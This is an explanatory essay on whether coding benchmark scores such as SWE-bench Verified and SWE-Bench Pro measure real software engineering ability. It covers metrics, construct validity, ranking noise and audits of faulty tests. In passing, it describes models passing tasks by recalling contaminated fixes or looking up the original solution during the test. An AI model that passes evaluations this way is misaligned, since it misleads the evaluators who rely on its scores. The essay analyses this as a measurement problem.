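# How far benchmark scores measure frontier AI capability, especially in large software engineering

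## What is a benchmark score made of?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. In software engineering, each task is a programming job, such as fixing a bug, and automatic tests usually check whether the model has done it. The published score is the percentage of tasks the model got right. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, publish these scores when they launch a new model.

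Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* says that benchmark scores increasingly inform decisions about which models to deploy, even though only a few percentage points often separate the top places on a leaderboard. OpenAI also uses the scores to assess safety. Its Preparedness Framework tracks catastrophic risks from its own models, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. A score that is too low could hide such a risk, and one that is too high could raise a false alarm. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also links flawed tests to bad safety decisions.

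### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced what has become the usual test of coding agents. Its tasks come from GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user reports a problem, a programmer submits a fix with some tests, and the project's maintainers merge it. The report can then serve as the task, the merged fix as the reference solution, and the tests as the way to grade an agent's answer.

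One example of a task is django__django-11099, which concerns a username check in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. The check should accept a new username only if it contains permitted characters, but Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that a username could end in an invisible line break and still pass. Django compares each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` marks the beginning, `$` marks the end, and the part between them allows letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation signs. In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of a text, so Grosse suggested the stricter markers `\A` and `\Z`.

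The agent receives this report and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, instructions and memory. In mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. For the Django bug, a model might search the code for "UsernameValidator", open the file it finds, change the pattern in two places, test a name with a line break, and stop.

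To grade the agent's work, the evaluation software applies its edits to the code and runs tests the agent has not seen. The relevant ones, in Django's *test_validators.py*, pass a list of names to each of the two username checks. Names such as "joe" and "jean-marc" must be accepted, and "trailingnewline" followed by a line break must produce an error. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, so SWE-bench labels them FAIL_TO_PASS. The same file tests password rules unrelated to the bug, such as the minimum length. These tests pass both before and after the repair (PASS_TO_PASS), and they catch an agent that fixes one thing and breaks another. The task counts as resolved only if every required test passes.

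An agent could follow Grosse's advice literally and still differ from the reference solution. The Django programmer who worked on the ticket found that `^` and `\A` behave identically here, so the merged change kept `^` and replaced only `$`. Both versions reject the bad username, so both should pass. The main argument for grading by tests is that correct solutions can differ in this way. Chen, Tworek and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that comparing code with the text of a reference solution cannot account for the huge number of different programs that do the same job.

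Because the Django repair is public, a model can pass without diagnosing the bug in two ways. One is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to students seeing the questions and answers before an exam. One of its examples is this Django task, for which Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair when given only the task's identifier. The other is answer retrieval, which means finding an existing solution during the test, for instance by looking up the old Django ticket online, instead of working one out.

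### Five things that move the figure

A score belongs to a combination of tasks, model, harness, budget and grader. A change to any of the five can change the percentage.

The tasks first. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that touched the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and discarded any case in which no test went from failing to passing or the software would not install or run properly. That left 2,294 tasks. On average the code runs to 438,000 lines, of which the reference solution adds or removes 33, so much of the work lies in finding the right place. (The Django repair, with two changed lines, is at the easy end.)

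OpenAI later paid 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and 500 were kept as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original set with its best harness. It scored 33.2% on the new set, although the model had not improved. Part of the rise may come from a larger share of easy tasks, though OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also cover different tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only 484 of the 500, the ones Epoch AI has validated on its own machines.

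The model's exact version affects the score, and so does its reasoning setting, which controls how much it works through before it acts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produced. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) compared 36 open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, using the same harness, instructions and limits for each. In under two years, models with under 40 billion parameters had gone from solving almost none of the tasks to solving a substantial share.

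The harness can matter more than the choice of model, so a score from a single harness can badly understate what a model can do. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that on one set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, solved 27 (54%) with a harness called SWE-Agent and 3 (6%) with a general-purpose one.

One remedy is to give every model the same plain harness, as SWE-bench does with mini-SWE-agent on its "bash only" leaderboard. *ProgramBench* (2026) argues that without special tools or prompts, any difference in score must come from the models, which seems a little too strong. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that developers tune their models for some harnesses more than others, so a common harness may suit one model better than another. Results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent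 are also not necessarily comparable, because the model passes its commands to the harness differently in each.

The budget limits the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), steps, time or money a model may use on a task. Zhou and colleagues allowed 250 steps and two hours, and counted any run that went over the time limit as a failure. *CrossSWE* (2026) allows 300 steps and $10 per run. *ProgramBench* has no cost limit, but any single command must finish within three minutes. A model that fails under one set of limits might succeed under another. The evaluator's own budget can also affect which models are tested. Zhou and colleagues left out DeepSeek's models, a strong Chinese family, because they took too long per task in trial runs. Budgets also include computing resources such as memory. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks constant on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench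 2.0, and found that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the machines with the tightest and loosest resource limits.

Finally, the grader turns the agent's work into a result. In coding benchmarks, the grader is mostly hidden tests, which can be wrong. OpenAI has found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Designers also have to choose how to combine the results of several checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a binary rule, where every check must pass, and a weighted rule, where the combined score must reach a threshold.

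### Same runs, different scores

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks three times each, and each task has ten hidden tests. The invented figures below show how many tests passed in each run.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The **resolved rate** is the share of tasks on which a solution passes every required test. In run 1 the agent resolves A and B, so the rate is 50%. The rate is also 50% in runs 2 and 3.

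**pass@1** is the chance of success on a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. Six of the twelve attempts succeeded, so pass@1 is again 50%. When an evaluator runs each task only once, as Zhou and colleagues did, pass@1 and the resolved rate are equal.

**pass@3** is the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds. A, B and C qualify, so it is 75%.

**pass^3** is the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeed. Only A qualifies, so it is 25%.

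A **partial score** gives credit for unfinished work. Here it is the share of all hidden tests passed, which is 108 out of 120, or 90%.

So one set of runs can yield any figure from 25% to 90%, and readers learn very little from a score unless they know which measure was used. Partial scores need the most care because an agent can earn a high one without fixing anything. A task in the original SWE-bench has about 121 tests on average, and only about 9 of them fail before the repair. If the others pass on the untouched code, an agent that did nothing would pass roughly 92% of the tests while resolving no task. When hardly any model finishes a task, partial scores can still separate near misses from hopeless attempts, but Chen and colleagues avoided them.

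Evaluators often make more attempts than the k in pass@k, because a figure from only k attempts is noisy. Chen and colleagues made 200 per task. If n is the number of attempts and c the number that succeeded, their estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of k attempts contains no success. For task C above, with one success in three, pass@2 is 1 − 1/3, or about 67%: there are three possible pairs of runs, and two of them include run 2. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

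A high pass@k is most useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked. In the same 2021 study, one version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt and 77.5% with the best of a hundred. But choosing the best attempt required the hidden tests. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, which is much closer than 77.5% to what a programmer without a ready-made test suite would get.

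*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, because an agent may succeed today and fail tomorrow. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the benchmark's simulated customer requests, and its pass^8 in the retail part was under 25%. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, probability of succeeding three times in a row. Cubing the success rate works for a single task but not for a whole benchmark. In the table, pass@1 is 50%, whose cube is 12.5%, yet pass^3 is 25% because the successes are concentrated on the easy task.

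### From single functions to whole programs

Coding benchmarks have become more demanding as models have improved. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, consists of 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the model the name of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, such as add one to every number in a list, and the model writes the function. There is no existing code for the model to search or break. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt.

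In 2023, SWE-bench moved the tasks into large existing software projects. The best model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its change in one go rather than work as an agent. By August 2024, the best agents resolved 20% of the full set. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% in February 2026.

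Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. Brand and Denain report that 87% are bug fixes and 9% are feature requests, that nearly half come from Django, and that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten. When they wrote, the top score had risen by only six points in the previous half-year. That may be an early sign of saturation, when top scores are too close to the maximum to separate models. The effective maximum can be well below 100%, because no honest solution passes a faulty test.

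Newer benchmarks cover a wider range of work. SWE-bench now has a multilingual version, with 300 tasks in nine programming languages. SWE-Bench Pro shifted the emphasis to new features and longer tasks. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *CrossSWE*, from November 2026, requires the agent to make coordinated changes across several code repositories. *ProgramBench*, from May 2026, goes furthest beyond single-function tasks by requiring the model to rebuild an entire program from scratch.

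## When does a score count as evidence of a capability?

An agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified has passed the required tests for 400 of 500 old issues, most of them bugs in Python projects. A buyer wants to know whether the model can do software engineering more generally, and the score is evidence of that ability only if several other things are also true.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for constructs, which are attributes such as intelligence that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) stresses that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. So a score of 80% might be good evidence that a model can repair well-described bugs in Django but poor evidence that it can do software engineering.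 Psychologists worry about two threats in particular. Under *construct under-representation*, the test leaves out part of the ability, such as reviewing a colleague's code. Under *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores depend on something else, such as whether the model has memorised the repair. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) applies the idea to machine learning and quotes two researchers who knew of no simple test for whether a benchmark is valid.

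### From 80% to "can do software engineering"

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the reasoning as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A the extra assumptions and I the conclusion. They borrow an image from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. One failed span can bring down the conclusion, however sound the others are. The coding example has three.

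Inferring task success from a test result assumes that the hidden tests accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task whose original test accepted incorrect solutions. The task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the reference solution converts it. The original test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 submitted solutions passed without the conversion. They would fail if the password were a number.

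Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together would justify generalizing from a benchmark's tasks to the wider class. The tasks must be independent of the model, drawn at random from the class, and sufficiently numerous. The number of tasks is the easiest condition to check. With 500 random draws and a score of 80%, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. Contamination violates the independence condition. The main difficulty is random drawing, because SWE-bench's creators filtered their tasks heavily and Django tasks dominate the resulting set. Strictly, an 80% score therefore estimates success only on issues that would have passed the same filters.

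A score on one benchmark may not carry over even to a similar one. Yu and colleagues report that in March 2026 the best agent on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scored 78.8%, while the best on SWE-Bench Pro scored 45.9%. In both benchmarks, agents change real projects in response to a description, so the success rate of about 80% on SWE-bench Verified did not hold for software issues in general.

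Even if the model does fix 80% of all reported bugs, whether that amounts to software engineering depends mostly on what "software engineering" means, and more data of the same kind cannot settle that. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine coding benchmarks that appear in the launch reports of the frontier models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They found an explicit statement of the ability being measured for only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. They had to infer the ability from the tasks for six others, and had too little information to do so for the ninth.

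Seven of those eight report a pass rate. Two go further. FrontierCode also uses a language model to judge, for example, the quality of the agent's tests and whether it followed the project's conventions, and SWE-Atlas includes answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and reorganising code. But a score on a benchmark that gives the agent a task description and checks the resulting code is weak evidence of whether the agent can work out what users need, design a system, review code or maintain it. Berndt and colleagues do not call any of the nine invalid, and they did not systematically audit how the designers had validated them.

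The 80% can therefore reasonably be taken to show only that the agent resolves most small, clearly described issues in popular Python projects with good test suites. That is still useful to know, provided the tests are sound and the model had not seen the answers.

### What 445 benchmark papers did

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often researchers attend to these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the other three. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Finally, 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

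One expert coded each paper with a detailed questionnaire, and a second person sorted the answers into standard categories. The team had 46 papers reviewed twice to check whether experts agreed. Average agreement was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages below mean little.

| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
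| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Scored answers by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |

About half of the definitions concerned something whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness", so the figure for definitions is less reassuring than it looks. In 61.2% of papers, the ability being tested was also a combination of several others, which a single score hides. On sampling, 12.3% of papers took tasks only from easily available data. The paper gives 27.0% in one place as the additional share that did so in part and in another as the total, so the true total is either 27% or about 39%. The 16% for statistics seems to me the hardest to excuse,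 since error bars usually take little work to calculate once the results are in.

These figures describe academic benchmarks in general. Only 5.7% of the papers were about generating code, and the review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Still, the missing definitions that Berndt and colleagues found in October 2026 suggest that newer coding benchmarks have the same problem.

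Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations. Here they are, with what each might mean for a bug-fixing benchmark:

1. Define the phenomenon. Say whether the target is bug fixing or software engineering, and list what the tasks leave out.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. A model that can repair the bug should not fail because it got the harness's command format wrong.
3. Build a representative set of tasks. Describe the population of issues first, then sample from it.
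4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data. A filtered version of an older benchmark should come with scores on both, as SWE-bench Verified did for GPT-4o.
5. Prepare for contamination. Keep some tasks private and test whether models already know the public ones.
6. Use statistics to compare models. Report the uncertainty with every main score.
7. Analyse the errors. If agents fail because a package would not install, the benchmark is partly measuring installation.
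8. Justify the benchmark's validity. Explain why these tasks and this scoring rule should stand for the ability, and compare the results with those of similar benchmarks.

They don't expect every benchmark to meet every point. In their worked example, they judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they question reading it as a test of logical reasoning. Reading a bug-fixing score as a measure of software engineering is the same kind of stretch.

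### Three accounts of validity

The recommendations leave open what "valid" means, and philosophers of psychology disagree about it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity. Its example is reasoning, but the accounts apply equally to coding.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a set of lawful relations that link it to other constructs and to things we can observe. Freiesleben turns this into a four-step procedure. Before writing any tasks, researchers would list the activities that make up software engineering, such as diagnosis, design, testing and review. They would also predict how the ability relates to others. They might predict, for example, that it rises with the ability to keep track of long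 documents and has little to do with writing poetry.

Next they would build a benchmark for each activity and check that it covers the activity and agrees with independent benchmarks of the same thing. If the benchmark were going to be used to predict results at work, they would check that too. They would then combine the benchmarks into a weighted average and see whether the correlations across many models match the network's predictions. If they don't, either the benchmark or the network has to change, and the data alone can't determine which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. On this account, SWE-bench Verified could at most be one small part of a measure of software engineering.

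Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane asked whether the evidence supports a particular conclusion from a score or a particular use of it. Researchers state the conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, look for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. In coding, the evidence needed depends largely on who is using the score. A developer that says its new model fixes more bugs than its last one needs fair, matched runs of both models. A company that wants an agent to repair its software unattended needs evidence from its own code, and evidence about what happens when a bad repair goes unnoticed, because the assessment includes the consequences of acting on the score.

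In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give a causal account of validity. They argue that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the results. A coding benchmark would then be valid only if software engineering ability is a real attribute of models, and models with more of it score higher because of it. If a model passes by recalling the old Django fix, the wrong thing caused the pass, however well its score agrees with other benchmarks.

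Freiesleben argues for the network. The causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and research into models' inner workings has mainly found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick and Kane's approach demands too little. It examines the conclusions people draw from a "reasoning" score but offers little help in saying what reasoning is, and Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs typically need a network. Networks should also be more practical for AI than for psychology, because researchers can easily run one model on dozens of benchmarks, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to take dozens of tests.

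The best reply I know of comes partly from the same author. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the argument-based account and add a theory of the construct as a condition only when the conclusion concerns a hidden ability. The conclusion "This agent will resolve most issues like these" requires no theory of software engineering. No one has a well-tested network for language models, either. Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which describes human abilities. He argues that people will read words like "reasoning" in their human sense anyway, so a human theory is a principled place to start. He seems right about the words, but his argument does not show that the abilities are related to one another in a model as they are in people.

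Borsboom and colleagues, who take a causal view of measurement, hold that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". This objection may be especially strong for AI, because if newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, almost any two benchmarks will correlate, whether or not they measure the same ability. Freiesleben answers that a real causal structure would produce correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary check. That may be right, but two benchmarks could easily pass it while measuring different abilities.

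For most readers of coding scores, the argument-based account looks like the better place to start, since they have a particular decision to make and can ask what it depends on. The network matters once a developer announces "software engineering capability" without qualification. Somebody then has to say what the ability includes. (Freiesleben regards the accounts as complementary, so much of the disagreement is about which to begin with.)

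### Level and ranking

Some decisions don't require an accurate success rate. A buyer choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is better. But a company deciding whether to let an agent work without review needs the actual success rate, and so does a developer checking whether its model has crossed a danger threshold.

A score can be wrong as a level and still put models in the right order. Suppose each model's score is its true success rate *t*, plus an error *c* that is the same for every model, plus an error *e* of its own. The gap between models A and B is then

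(t_A − t_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Comparing models on the same benchmark cancels out any error they share. If lenient tests raise every model's score by ten points, the scores are too high but the ranking is still correct. The ranking is wrong only when differences in the models' errors favor the weaker model by more than the true gap between them.

The classic case of a ranking that held on a new test set is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports how models did on a new set built by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, but kept their order. In one easier version of the new set, none of the original top 13 moved by more than one place.

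AI judges can also agree on how models rank but disagree on how well they score. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific requests, three AI judges graded 1,602 runs by nine models and put the models in nearly the same order (0.955, where 1 is complete agreement). Yet two of the judges gave two models an average above 8, while the third gave no model an average that high. Whether a model had reached 8 therefore depended on the judge.

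Rankings on coding benchmarks have been less stable than those on ImageNet. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the top thirty agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The leader lost 16.6 points, from 78.8% to 62.2%, and dropped to fifth, while the runner-up lost 12.0 and took first place. An earlier and much milder correction, *UTBoost* (2025), still changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard.

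Some models have had more practice than others at the kind of task being tested, which is another source of error that does not cancel out. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' rankings differed between two mathematics benchmarks, but became much more consistent once every model had trained on that kind of task before the test.

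So a ranking needs its own evidence that it reflects capability. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) gives an example involving programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same thing. One program beat another by 65.5 to 64.3 on a collection of literary texts, possibly because it marked fewer words in general, which suited an answer key that marked only certain kinds.

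Even with perfect tests and no contamination, the difference between neighbouring ranks can be due to chance. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of 30 July 2026, when the top two entries had each resolved 396 of the 500 tasks. For each pair of neighbours in the top thirty, it compared the tasks that only one of the two had resolved. There were typically about 61 such tasks, and they split almost evenly, with a median gap between neighbours of one task. None of the 29 pairs differed by more than chance could explain.

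The same method did separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the much larger original SWE-bench, where scores ran from 0.2% to 52.6%. Liu and colleagues recommend publishing tiers instead of ranks. Under their main rule, the top thirty entries on Verified form three tiers, and the highest tier holds eight entries with scores from 76.4% to 79.2%.

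## What happens when the tasks themselves are faulty?

Both tiers and ranks depend on correct grading. By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI investigated whether the models had stalled or the remaining tasks were faulty. It published its findings on 23 February, stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation five months later.

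### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had created Verified to remove tasks from the original benchmark that had vague descriptions, unfair tests, or environments in which tests failed for unrelated reasons. Three developers independently rated each candidate task.

The audit covered the 138 of the 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for things the task description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had some other problem.

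The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

One faulty task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its companion program, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user wanted the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare. The merged change put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. An agent that produces correct diagrams but gives its function a different name fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

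Another example comes from SymPy, an algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The bug in the task description is that the function misses *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a* evenly. But the merged change fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues, which the description didn't mention.

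### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The replacement should have avoided the Pylint problem. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks that the data company Scale AI collected from 41 actively maintained projects. The 731 public tasks come from 11 of these projects. Scale AI keeps another 858 private so it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from code it bought from startups. The designers left out tasks that needed changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

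Each task also includes more information than a bug report. People rewrote the problem statement and added a list of requirements. If the tests depend on specific function or class names, an "interface" section lists them. Reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad, and the designers ran the rest several times to remove any with unstable results.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, with analysis by Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks registration without one. In another task, from a project called flipt, a test requires a wrong answer. The number 3 is not in the list 5,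 3.14159, 4, so a check called "is not one of" should return true, but the test expects false. The original programmers had made that mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark copied the tests from before the fix.

OpenAI's own audit of Pro followed in July 2026. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code to see whether a developer could reasonably have inferred a missing detail, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before consulting the filter's analysis. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) and the second found 249 (34.1%), from which OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.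 Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts may be too low.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests require particular implementation details, as with Pylint. Underspecified prompts leave out something the tests require, as with SymPy. Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. In another flipt task, the agent has to add a cache (a store of recent results), but the tests cover only the error cases, so a cache that never saves or finds anything gets full marks. Misleading prompts steer the agent toward a wrong solution. In a task from the webclients project, the prompt describes a function as receiving one type of object (an Element), but the test passes it another (a Document).

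The engineers blamed low test coverage for faults in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents blamed it in 4.1%. A lenient test is probably harder to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong.

### How a model can pass a broken task

The best model at the time scored 80.3% on Pro's public tasks, passing about 587 of them. The engineers had left only 482 tasks unmarked, so even if the model passed all of those, at least 105 of its passes were on tasks they considered broken. Using the agents' count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. If the model passed 90% of the tasks the engineers left unmarked, it also passed about 153 of the ones they considered broken, or 61% of them.

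OpenAI called the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". A model that failed all 82 but passed the other 418 would score 83.6%. But on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, with 97%. That is 485 of 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the faulty ones.

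When tests have low coverage, a model can pass with a wrong answer. To pass a strict test, it has to produce a detail that the task never mentioned. It may guess the detail with help from the conventions of the surrounding code, or it may remember or look up the original fix. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked nearly impossible. The reviewers may also have been wrong, and a competent developer could have worked the detail out. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Strict tests make contamination more damaging, though, because a model that has seen the answer has an advantage over one that can only solve the problem.

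Faults can move a score in either direction. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured both kinds of error in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that it drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had an AI judge decide whether each solution really worked. Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If p is the share of tasks a model truly solves, its expected score is then

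s = 0.76p + 0.085(1 − p)

A model that truly solves 80% of the tasks would score about 62%, and one that solves 10% would score about 15%. The two errors cancel at a true solve rate of around 26%, so scores are too high for models below that rate and too low for models above it. The faults also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as less than 7.

These figures imply that a perfect model would score 76%, but the best models had reached 80.3% by July. Either 30 tasks were too few to give accurate rates, or newer models had become better at producing what the tests expect. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with Pro. It put DeepSWE's error rates at only 1.1% and 0.3%.

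### How large is the error?

Overly strict tests are hard to identify because a failed test looks the same whether the solution or the test was wrong. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read each task's description and tests and judge whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. A task counted as too strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks where the answer was already known, the pair caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. In one flagged Django task, a date picker crashes when someone submits an enormous year. According to the bug report, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the result is exactly "0-0-0".

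Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the top 30 entries on Verified, of which 61% now passed. Looser tests let more solutions pass on any task, so they also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks then passed. If all the newly passing solutions were correct, each top-30 entry would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound because a solution may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks.

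Lenient tests, by contrast, inflate scores. The stronger tests from Yu and colleagues rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions that had passed, about one in five, and lowered the top thirty agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix modified. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), reports that running all the developers' existing tests showed an average of 7.8% of the passing solutions from three tools to be incorrect, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points.

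On Verified, the two errors are of similar size and opposite sign, so it is hard to say with confidence whether a score of 80% is too high or too low. This is partly because auditors define "correct" differently. Yu and colleagues reject solutions to the Django password task that would fail on a numeric password. Someone else could reasonably object that the issue never asked for numeric passwords to work, in which case the original test was fine and the stronger one is too strict.

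Scale AI published its own repair of Pro in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking faults flagged by two AI-assisted audits. When the tests required something unstated, the engineers added it to the instructions. A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution then had to solve the task from the new text. When the tests were at fault, the engineers usually discarded the task.

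One repaired task, from a security scanner called vuls, requires the agent to report the names of installed Mac applications. Agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample", and none of the four setups in the audit solved it. Once the instructions mentioned removing ".app", all five systems that tried the task succeeded. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version, failing four.

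That score suggests that faults in the benchmark caused many of the old failures, though memorised fixes may account for some of the success. The repairs also change the tasks slightly, because agents can now read requirements they once had to work out. Deng and colleagues had already acknowledged that Pro's detailed instructions test whether an agent can carry out a specified change more than whether it can resolve ambiguity.

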